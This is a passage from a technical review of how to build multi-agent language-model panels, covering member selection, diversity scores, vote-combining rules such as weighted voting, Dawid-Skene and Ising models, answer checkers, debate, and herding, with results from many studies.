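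Marjanović and colleagues report the most discouraging evidence for large mixed panels. They tried eight ways of choosing groups from their 23 models, including by size, accuracy and diversity, and took five answers from each model. Adding models nearly always lowered accuracy relative to the best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the only groups that beat their best member were some of those drawn from a single model family. On two other science tests, groups chosen partly or wholly for accuracy gained up to about 2 points when a judge model picked the answer.

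Two features of this study made it hard for mixed panels to beat their best member. First, the best member also had five answers to combine, which raised the top score on Humanity's Last Exam from 29.4% for one answer to 32.2% with a vote and 36.5% with the judge. Second, the models ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so large groups inevitably included weak ones. The votes also relied on software that grouped free-text answers by similarity and may have split or merged some wrongly. The study is good evidence against adding whatever models are available, but weaker evidence against a panel of three strong ones.

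Marjanović and colleagues suggest getting diversity from prompts or tools instead, because agents built on one model are about equally capable, but they didn't test this. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) is more favorable to mixing models, and finds that doing so delays the point at which adding agents stops helping. It also finds that variety reliably improves results only among correct lines of reasoning, which is one more reason to start with accurate agents.

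### Procedures for choosing members

The simplest way to choose models is to take the most accurate ones. Turkmen and colleagues prove that this is the best choice for true-or-false questions if the models err independently and each is right more than half the time. Any better procedure therefore has to use the correlations between errors.

One way to choose a team of models is to score its diversity as well as its accuracy. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) scores each team on its members' average accuracy, how weakly their errors are correlated, and how differently they spread probability over the answer options. The last term can detect when two models miss the same question but put the most probability on different wrong answers. Each team had three members, drawn from 11 open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

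| How the team was chosen | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|
| At random | 71.94% |
| By accuracy alone | 74.72% |
| By accuracy and both kinds of diversity | 75.52% |

Choosing teams by accuracy alone gained 2.78 points over random teams. Adding the diversity terms raised the gain by only 0.80 points, to 3.58, even though models of similar size should be a favorable case for them. The improvement was consistent, with no loss on any of the seven tests, and it carried over to six others.

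Turkmen and colleagues instead choose models by mutual information, which measures how much the models' answers reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. Their greedy procedure starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers most reduce the remaining uncertainty, until the budget runs out. A model that always gives the same answers as one already chosen adds no information, however accurate it is.

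On the medical statements, selecting models by accuracy alone meant choosing four from OpenAI in a row. The greedy procedure chose GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate), GPT-4.1 (82.2%), Qwen3-235B (77.4%), Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%). A cruder rule that penalized all similarity between answers soon added a model that was only 66.8% accurate. With five members, the greedy panel was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so the greedy panel reduced error by less than a percentage point while using five times as many calls.

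The method also needs many graded questions, because it estimates how often each pattern of answers occurs with each correct answer. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of true and false answers, and there were only about 6,700 statements, so many patterns were rare or absent. This is probably why panels of all the available models did worse than panels of about five.

When another model writes the final answer, the best partners also depend on that model. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial puzzle whose answer is yes if an odd number of three yes-or-no clues are yes. The final model holds one clue and two agents hold the others. Each of these agents seems useless alone, and they rarely disagree. Two other agents are each right 80% of the time. Selecting by accuracy, disagreement or mutual information picks these two, which allow the final model at most 90% accuracy,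 while the agents holding the clues allow 100%.

Their most thorough method, model-first greedy, tests candidates with the final model. At each step it tries adding each model to the panel, keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on 400 graded questions, and then picks that model's best prompt. Truth-prediction greedy, which takes less computation, trains a small classifier to predict the right answer from the candidates' answers and chooses the candidates that most improve its predictions. The researchers compared both methods with simpler rules on competition mathematics (AIME), causal reasoning (CLadder) and MMLU-Pro, using each to select five of the 40 combinations of model and prompt.

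| How the five were chosen | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro | Calls to the final model during selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts of the best model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 0 |
| Five most accurate | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% | 0 |
| Most disagreement, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% | 0 |
| Truth-prediction greedy | 61.1% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 0 |
| Model-first greedy | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 16,000 |
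| No selection (all 40) | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% | 0 |

On AIME, five prompts of one model did badly because their replies tended to be all right or all wrong together, and the final model often needed only a few right replies to find the answer. The AlpacaEval result was the reverse, so a builder can't choose between one model and several without also testing the final model. Zhang and colleagues used fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the AIME gap may be a different size in current systems.

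As the last row shows, giving the final model all 40 replies, shortened to fit, worked about as well as the most compute-intensive selection method on two of the three tests. Selection mainly avoided having to generate and read 40 replies for every question, so whether it is worth 16,000 test calls depends on how many questions the panel will answer.

All these methods require graded questions, but the compression measure from Tieman and Markou doesn't. They used it to rank all 501,942 possible five-model panels from 38 models by diversity, and took the top 200. These panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels and slightly more right ones, at 72.4 per 100 questions compared with 71.6. But when a panel had to abstain unless four of five members agreed, the diverse panels abstained more often and were no more accurate when they did answer.

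### Diversity scores often measure weakness

Some common diversity scores mostly restate how accurate the models are. Kim audited five scores, including one called strict diversity, which is the share of questions that two models don't both get right. Its correlation with the members' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99 on all three tests. Much of this follows from arithmetic:

strict diversity = first error rate + second error rate − share both get wrong

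The earlier pair of agents, which missed 20 and 30 of 100 questions, including 12 in common, has a strict diversity of 38%. If an agent that misses 40 questions replaces the one that missed 20, and the new pair shares 20 mistakes, strict diversity rises to 50%. The score rises even though the new agent is weaker and the pair shares more mistakes.

Choosing panels by such a score can therefore be worse than ignoring diversity. Across Kim's sets of three, higher strict diversity went with a worse result relative to the best member, with rank correlations of −0.68, −0.57 and −0.43. The share of questions that two members both miss was a better signal. After Kim adjusted for the best and average accuracy, panels with fewer joint mistakes did better on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, while the result on MuSiQue was unclear. But the relationship weakened after adjusting for the accuracy of all three members.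 With this adjustment, none of the five scores added much to the prediction in an exploratory test on new questions.

A builder who has graded answers and plans to use a majority vote doesn't need a diversity score at all. For three agents, the vote's error rate is exactly

3 × (average share that a pair both get wrong) − 2 × (share that all three get wrong)

The first term counts a question three times if all three models miss it, and the second subtracts the two extra counts. A computer can calculate this in moments for all 4,060 sets of three from 30 models, without calling any model again. Diversity scores are more useful when there are no graded answers, or when a model writes the final answer and each test of a panel costs money.

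Searching thousands of panels will turn up some that look good by luck, so Kim recommends choosing both the panel and the best single model on one set of questions and comparing them on another. The second set has to be large. If one of the two is right and the other wrong on 10% of 450 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.5 points, which is more than most of the selection methods gained. It would take about 4,000 questions to reduce the standard error to half a point, which is small enough to distinguish a one-point gain from chance.

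## Choosing the rule that combines the answers

Rules for combining answers differ mainly in what they need besides the answers. Some use the agents' probabilities, some need graded questions or a large batch of ungraded ones, and others need another model or a way to check answers. This extra information can improve the result only if it is reliable.

### Counting votes and knowing when to stop

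A plurality vote picks the most common answer, so it needs only the answers and fails whenever the most common one is wrong. It is still hard to improve on for repeated samples from one model, because there is no basis for trusting one sample more than another. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that counting every vote equally is the best way to combine the answers when agents are equally accurate and err independently.

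The builder still has to decide how many samples to take. Many samples merely repeat earlier ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples on the same question. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, therefore decide after each answer whether to ask again. From the votes so far, they estimate the probability P that the leading answer really is the model's most common one, allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet. Sampling stops at a fixed maximum or when

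s × P / (1 − P)

reaches a chosen threshold, where s is the number of different answers so far. This approximates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. With the settings in their experiments, two matching answers give about 37, and a 3–2 split gives about 4. A threshold of 30 would therefore end sampling after two matching answers but continue it after a 3–2 split.

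On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three samples per question to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed 100. The reduction in tokens was smaller, because sampling tended to stop early on easy questions, which have shorter solutions. The method reduces the computation needed for voting but does not make it more accurate, because voting still returns the model's most common answer when that answer is wrong.

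### Averaging probabilities

If agents give a probability for each option, a builder can combine these with the arithmetic or the geometric mean. The two means can favor different options when one agent is nearly certain. Suppose there are two options, and two agents give option A a probability of 0.9 while a third gives it 0.001. The arithmetic mean for A is 0.60, so A wins. The normalized geometric mean is 0.30, so the other option wins. With the geometric mean, one agent can overrule the others, which is useful if its certainty is justified and harmful if it is overconfident. Capping every probability at 0.95 would raise the third agent's probability for A to 0.05 and the normalized geometric mean for A to 0.62.

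*RE-PRESENT* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with the geometric mean on seven multiple-choice tests of 1,000 questions each, using two panels of five open models.

| | Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Best member on each test | 77.7% | 85.3% |
| Majority vote | 78.8% | 86.4% |
| Geometric mean | 80.3% | 86.7% |
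| Oracle accuracy | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The geometric mean gained 1.5 points over voting for the smaller models but only 0.3 for the larger ones, probably in part because the larger models were badly overconfident. On questions where at most three of the five agreed, the larger models gave their own answers a median probability of 0.998 but were right only 40.5% of the time on average. Xiong and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the most trustworthy model for each question using signals such as confidence and agreement, but it did no better than the geometric mean.

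Asking disputed questions in a different form worked better. Each model answered again with the options in reverse order, and once more with only the two leading options. Including the new probabilities in the geometric mean raised average accuracy to 81.5% and 87.5%, compared with 80.8% and 87.2% from repeated samples that used about as many tokens.

Some systems average the models' probabilities for each next token, so that several models write one answer together. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the software has to match one model's tokens to another's, and wrong matches distort the average. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can lower accuracy. On a trivia test, the best model alone scored 72.1%, but with one matching method the two best models together scored 67.5% and the three best scored 59.6%.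 Giving less weight to tokens and models that disagreed with the rest raised the pair's score to 72.2% and the trio's to 72.9%, about level with the best model. With a more accurate matching method, this reweighting added only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average across six tests.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

With graded questions, a builder can measure each agent's accuracy and give better agents more weight. Suppose there are two possible answers and agents err independently. A vote from an agent with accuracy p then multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for the vote is

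log(p / (1 − p))

For agents that are right 85%, 65% and 65% of the time, the weights are 1.73, 0.62 and 0.62. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.24, so the best agent outvotes them when both disagree with it. This is the right decision, because in those cases the best agent is right 62% of the time.

Weighting raises this panel's accuracy from 81% to 85%, the same as the best agent alone. The weaker agents never change the answer, but their votes help show how far to trust it. When all three agents agree, they are right 95% of the time. Adding another agent with 65% accuracy would let the three weaker agents together outvote the best one, but accuracy would rise only to 85.5%.

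Ai and colleagues extend the formula to questions with K options, in a rule they call Optimal Weight:

log((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

With four options, the weights of the same agents are 2.83, 1.72 and 1.72. Two weaker agents that agree now outvote the best one, because independent agents seldom pick the same one of the three wrong options. Real models pick the same wrong option more often, as the Helm leaderboard showed, so the formula can give too much weight to agreement.

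Shared mistakes cause a similar problem when there are two options, because three near-copies of one model together get three times the weight that model should have. Weighting votes by accuracy raised the score of Kohli's nine judges on the main dataset only slightly, from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Another approach is to choose weights for the panel as a whole. Komiyama and colleagues search for the weights that make the right answer win on as many graded questions as possible. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B scored 90.0% and the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 scored 73.0% with practically unlimited voting. A weighted mix of the two scored 93.3%, which is one more of the 30 problems than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone. In a fairer test, Komiyama and colleagues learned weights on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one. The weighted panels matched or beat their best member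 in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without graded questions in 1979. A common version of it works like this:

1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally right.
2. Estimate each agent's error rates by comparing its answers with the provisional ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.
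4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because agreement depends on accuracy. If two agents with accuracies p and q err independently on two-option questions, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The 85% agent agrees with each 65% agent on 60.5% of questions, and the two 65% agents agree with each other on 54.5%. If every agent is better than chance, these three agreement rates determine all three accuracies exactly.

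But if the weaker agents share mistakes and agree on 80% of questions, the same calculation estimates the best agent's accuracy at 64% and that of the other two at 89% each, so the weaker agents get the most weight. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, below plain majority vote.

Ai and colleagues use the same kind of information in two newer rules. One finds the accuracies that best explain the observed agreement rates and puts them into the Optimal Weight formula. The other adapts an older rule, Surprisingly Popular, which selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the older rule with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes, and on average people predict that 92% will. The right answer, no, gets 20%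 of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule selects it.

The rule depends on an informed minority that expects to be outvoted. Ai and colleagues replaced people's predictions with agreement rates, and proved that the right answer's expected advantage is then no larger than in a plain vote when agents err independently. They therefore propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, which scores each option as follows:

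votes for the option − votes expected if the other agents had answered differently

For each agent, the rule uses past agreement rates to calculate how likely that agent would be to choose the option if one of the other agents had answered differently. It repeats this for each of the other agents and averages the probabilities. The sum of all the agents' averages is the option's expected votes.

Suppose two perfect agents give one answer and two agents that guess at random both give the other. A plain vote is tied at 2–2. Under the new rule, the expected count is 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one. The right answer received more votes than expected, so the rule selects it. The correction is modest, however. In the panel with accuracies of 85%, 65% and 65%, the rule still selects the two weaker agents' answer when they disagree with the best one.

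Ai and colleagues tested these rules on judging which of two responses is better, answering MMLU questions, and predicting which mothers would drop out of a health information program in India. They used four models, including GPT-4o.

| | Judging responses | MMLU | Predicting dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
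| Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The best rule gained 0.5 to 1.5 points over a majority vote, with almost no overhead. Panels that included weaker models gained up to 14.2 points, since equal votes give weak models too much influence. The best single model still did better on MMLU, but finding it requires graded questions.

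### Modelling shared mistakes

A rule can also estimate which agents tend to vote together and take that into account. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a formula from the physics of magnets. For yes-or-no questions, let v be 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote. The probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

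exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

where the second sum counts each pair of judges once. Here hⱼ is judge j's own tendency to say yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive when judges j and k say yes together more often than their separate tendencies explain. The model learns these values from ungraded questions, with an iterative method like Dawid and Skene's.

If the W values are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap. If they differ between answers, the pattern of agreement is evidence too. Suppose each judge says yes half the time whatever the right answer is, but the judges nearly all vote alike when the answer is yes and vote independently when it is no. A weighted vote does no better than guessing, because no single vote carries any information. In a large panel, checking whether the votes are lopsided would almost always reveal the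 answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that rules that assume independence can keep making errors for this reason, even when every judge is better than chance and however large the panel is.

Tests of the method used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges had to decide whether a text answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

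| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted votes, independence assumed | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same W for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate W for each answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over equal votes are unusually large. The comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it shows that the rule improves an existing panel but not that the panel outperforms that judge alone.

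The method also needs a lot of data, and these results used between 1,000 and 3,000 ungraded items per task. Six judges form 15 pairs, which requires 30 W values if each of the two possible right answers has its own set, and 20 judges would require 380. Turkmen and colleagues had the same difficulty estimating how often each pattern of answers occurs, and simple weighted votes sometimes did better in large panels.

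### Evidence against rules that use only the agents' answers

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether any rule could find the truth from the agents' responses without an external check. They used five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, and sampled each model 25 times per question at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0. They pooled the samples taken at 1.0 into a mixed panel with 125 votes per question.

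The questions all had two possible answers. There were 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 on events after the models' training and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers tried five rules:

- a majority vote
- the answer with the highest stated confidence
- votes weighted by stated confidence
- votes weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- Surprisingly Popular

No rule consistently beat a single sample. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left the larger gpt-oss-120B at 80%. On questions about future events, every rule stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models were much better at predicting how other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was right, so these predictions and the models' stated confidence were poor guides to which answer was correct.

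Some of these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models got wrong, so wrong majorities are expected on its yes-or-no questions. On common-sense questions, voting appeared to cut gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%. This would require its samples to be nearly unanimous when the majority was right and split about 60–40 when it was wrong. With splits that close, changing the temperature should often change the most common answer, but it did so in only 1.5% of cases on these questions. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the researchers collected or read the answers.

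The random-string control tested whether models agree when no answer is correct. Each of 10,000 prompts contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models chose the same letter more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to similar built-in biases. But the models may have favored letters that appeared in the string, so the result is weak evidence of how often they share mistakes on real questions.

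These findings are compatible with the gains that Ai and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues report, because the conditions differ in several ways:

- **Source of the weights.** The successful rules estimate reliability from how agents vote across many questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mostly used what models said about their own confidence or about other models. Their version of Surprisingly Popular did no better than Ai and colleagues' theory would suggest.
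- **Differences between agents.** Much of the testing by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues combined samples from one model, which have no differences in accuracy for weights to exploit.
- **Baseline.** The successful rules beat a majority vote, which is a lower bar than the best single model.
- **Number of questions.** With 100 questions, the margin of error is around 10 points, so a gain of 1 point would be invisible.

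Weights based on agreement are worth testing if a builder has a mixed panel and thousands of past questions. The agents' stated confidence is a much less promising basis for weights.

### Letting another model write the answer

When another model reads all the answers and writes its own, its score doesn't show how much it gained from having several answers. In the comparison on 200 questions described earlier, Kim measured this by testing the final model, GPT-5.6 Luna, under four conditions:

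- **Direct:** the model answers without help.
- **Single-slot:** it sees one agent's answer and two slots marked as empty.
- **Duplicate:** it sees the same answer in all three slots.
- **Multi-candidate:** it sees three separately generated answers.

| Agents | Direct | Single-slot | Duplicate | Multi-candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 46.5% | 45.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Stronger | 46.5% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

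The total gain is Multi-candidate minus Direct. Either of the middle conditions can serve as a control that splits this total in two:

total gain = (Multi-candidate − control) + (control − Direct)

The first bracket is the effect of having additional answers, which varies with the control used. With the weaker agents, the additional answers lowered the result by 3.7 points compared with Single-slot but raised it by 2.7 points compared with Duplicate. With the stronger agents, they raised it by 6.7 or 3.3 points, depending on the control.

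The difference arises because repeating an answer affects the final model, which may treat copies as agreement. In an exploratory analysis, repeating a wrong answer from the weaker agents lowered accuracy by 8.7 points compared with showing it once, while repeating a right answer from the stronger agents raised it by 5.8 points. Most of the weaker agents' answers were wrong, so the Duplicate condition did badly and made three different answers look good by comparison. Someone deciding whether to pay for more agents would realistically otherwise use one answer, not three copies of it, so Single-slot is the more useful control for that decision.

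A final model can also miss information if it gets only short answers. In another of Kim's experiments, each agent worked from different documents. The final model scored 47.2% from the agents' answers, 65.6% from the documents themselves and 65.7% from both. On a second test, the three scores were 74.7%, 91.0% and 80.7%, so adding the agents' answers to the documents lowered the score. If the source documents fit in the prompt, a builder should first test the final model with those alone.

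The final model can act as a judge and pick one of the answers instead of writing a new one. This doesn't necessarily beat voting. Komiyama and colleagues generated five answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each AIME 2025 problem. Majority voting scored 85.4%, compared with 82.9% for a language model that judged the answers in a knockout tournament and about 80% for reward models, which are trained to score answers.

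Judges may do better if they compare specific steps instead of whole solutions. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge matching steps into a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each branching point, a judge sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks a branch. They also trained the judge not to favor a branch just because more agents supported it. Across four ways of generating solutions, the method beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average, while an ordinary judge did no better than the vote. On GSM8K, when the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the method recovered the right answer 65% of the time. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the gain may differ for stronger models.

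### Checking answers from outside the panel

Software can sometimes check an answer, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. With a perfect checker, the panel is right whenever any agent is right, so it reaches its oracle accuracy. For the five GPT-OSS-20B answers to each AIME problem, that would be 91.0%, compared with 85.4% for voting.

Checkers help most when right answers are rare. If a model is right 10% of the time, 25 independent samples include at least one right answer 93% of the time. A vote on the same samples would usually fail if most of the wrong answers were the same.

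Voting can work wherever the right answer is the most common one. Self-consistency raised accuracy on math problems by counting answers without checking any of them. That result doesn't fit Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' conclusion that voting works in mathematics because checkers can filter out wrong answers. A checker adds the ability to find right answers that aren't the most common.

An imperfect checker limits how much extra sampling can help. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first accepted answer. If the model is right 10% of the time, the returned answer is right 69% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the returned answer is right 17% of the time, and taking more samples doesn't raise that figure. On very hard problems, a builder may therefore gain more from improving the checker than from adding agents.

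## Deciding whether the agents should see each other's answers

So far, each agent has answered alone, and a rule has combined the answers. A builder can also let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the vote. This can spread a fact or an argument that only one agent has, but it can also spread a mistake, and an agent that copies another's answer adds no evidence to the vote. If the fourth agent in the syringe example read the others' working, it might find its mistake in 17 × 4. But if it persuaded two of the three correct agents instead, the panel's answer would change from 408 to 398.

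### How unequal influence shrinks a panel

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. It covers numerical estimates. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it can see, usually including its own:

agent i's new estimate = Σ Tᵢⱼ × (agent j's current estimate)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to one. If every agent gives weight to every other, directly or through other agents, the estimates normally converge on a weighted average of the first estimates. An agent's influence, sᵢ, is the weight of its first estimate in that average. Agents are influential when other influential agents give them a lot of weight (sⱼ = Σ sᵢTᵢⱼ).

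Suppose the first estimates have independent errors that average zero and have the same variance v. The final answer then has variance

v × Σ sᵢ²

so the group is worth 1/Σ sᵢ² independent agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, call this the effective sample size. It resembles the effective number of votes, but here the loss comes from unequal weights.

When ten agents have equal influence, the effective number of agents is ten. If one agent has half the influence and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number is 1/(0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)²) = 3.6.

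A coordinator can easily end up with that much influence. Suppose it reads all nine other agents, they read only the coordinator, and in each round every agent moves its estimate halfway towards the average of the estimates it reads. If the coordinator's first estimate is 10 days too high and the others are exactly right, all ten are 5 days too high after one round. A plain average of the first estimates would have been only 1 day too high. The effective number in this design stays below four however many agents are added. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves more generally that a growing group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero.

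Unequal influence helps when it matches the agents' quality. For example, half the influence is optimal for a coordinator whose error variance is one-ninth of each other agent's. If the agents are equally good, though, no pattern of communication in this model beats the plain average of their first answers.

Language models' errors are rarely independent to begin with, so unequal influence does less harm. If their first estimates have a correlation of 0.4, ten agents with equal influence are equivalent to 2.2 independent agents, and the ten with unequal influence are equivalent to 1.8.

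Liu and colleagues tested how well DeGroot's model describes small Qwen models that discussed numerical estimates. Their prompts gave each agent a reason to keep some of its original view, so they extended the formula to allow for this. The predicted group estimates accounted for 74% of the variance in the actual ones.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 24 agents different clues to a problem and made the most prominent agent confidently wrong. When each agent read only its most prominent peers, the group usually adopted the wrong answer. Letting agents read many peers raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. Removing the confidently wrong agent also prevented the failure. Software chose which messages each agent saw, so the result reflects what a builder puts in the prompt, not a limit on the models' own attention.

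### Debate compared with voting

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced a form of debate in which agents answer a question, read all the other answers and revise their own. The next year, Smit and colleagues found that debate doesn't reliably beat simpler methods such as self-consistency. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues take this to mean that the benefits of debate depend heavily on the task and the settings.

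A debate between agents usually ends in a vote, so if it beats a single agent, the vote alone may explain the gain. To test whether the discussion itself helps, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of one model and seven tests, covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, common sense and preference judgments.

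| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

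The vote did better than debate with far less computation. It needs five answers per question, while two rounds of debate need 15 and five rounds need 30. Debate prompts are also longer.

The averages make debate look worse than it was on most of the tests. For Qwen, the whole deficit came from arithmetic and word problems. Voting scored 99% on arithmetic, while two rounds of open debate scored 76%. On the other five tests, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%, a difference too small to mean much. For Llama, voting stayed ahead on those five tests, 66.1% to 64.7%.

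When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, open debate did better than a vote on medical questions, scoring 84.2% after two rounds compared with 82.4%. On word problems, similar role-playing panels scored at most 89.0% with debate and 93.7% with a vote. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gained nothing from debate on either of the two tests the researchers tried.

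These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at recognizing a good argument. But *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) also found that debate among copies of one model amplified errors and often did worse on hard tests than one model working alone.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents learn only by counting one another's answers. The model represents each agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching color for each.

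Say five agents each start with an urn holding six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each is right with probability 60%, so on average three of the five answers are right. One round adds a ball to each urn for every answer, so the average urn then has nine balls out of 15 for the right answer, which is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, everyone's belief in the right answer rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. These changes cancel on average, which makes the process a martingale.

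The vote can still get worse when agents see each other's answers, because their beliefs become correlated. Five independent agents with 60% accuracy produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they instead all adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 68% to 60%.

The proof assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, and that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Real agents read reasoning as well as answers, so debate can raise accuracy if they spot errors more often than they accept bad arguments.

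Both things happened when Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 discuss science questions. On a question about the distance to a quasar, Claude first calculated 6 billion parsecs. When the other agents' answers differed, it rechecked the calculation and changed its answer to 8 billion, which was right and won the vote. On a question about which stars a telescope could observe, only Claude allowed for a star so bright that it would overload the detector, but the group chose a more detailed answer that was wrong.

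In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the urn model predicts. The exception was the design with a central agent, where Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was 43% after two rounds, compared with 81% for a single agent. Lost independence alone can't explain a drop that large.

The researchers also tried three changes that favor correct answers. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. Both scored about 76.3% after two rounds with Qwen, roughly 3 points better than ordinary debate but no better than the original vote. This makes sense because following the majority mostly spreads the answer that the original vote would have given.

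The third change locked in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it, and raised accuracy to 82.9% after five rounds. It requires an answer key, so it only shows how much accuracy a debate could gain if no right answer were ever lost.

### Herding

Agents that answer in turn can all settle on a wrong answer even if each one reasons perfectly. Suppose every agent has private evidence that points to the right one of two answers 70% of the time, and can see all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agents agree, the third should join them even when its own evidence points to the other answer, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its answer then gives the fourth agent no new information, and every later agent follows for the same reason, in what economists call an information cascade.

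The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the next two are in the same position. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%, even with a thousand agents. A majority vote of nine independent agents would be wrong only 9.9% of the time.

Tian and colleagues measured how seeing earlier votes affected their four models. The answer that received the first vote won on 54.1% of the questions when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. Some agents that could see the votes mentioned the existing majority as a reason for their choice. This shows that the votes became more dependent. It doesn't show that the group was wrong more often, because the first vote may have gone to the right answer.

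When the agents could see which model wrote each answer, the share of questions on which GPT-5's answer won rose from 29.8% to 40.9%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%, mainly because more agents voted for their own answers.

With names and votes hidden, the group scored 87.4% on these questions and the best single model scored 85.9%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At least one agent was right on 95.5% of the questions. Tian and colleagues don't report a vote on the first answers, so we can't separate the value of the discussion from that of having four models.

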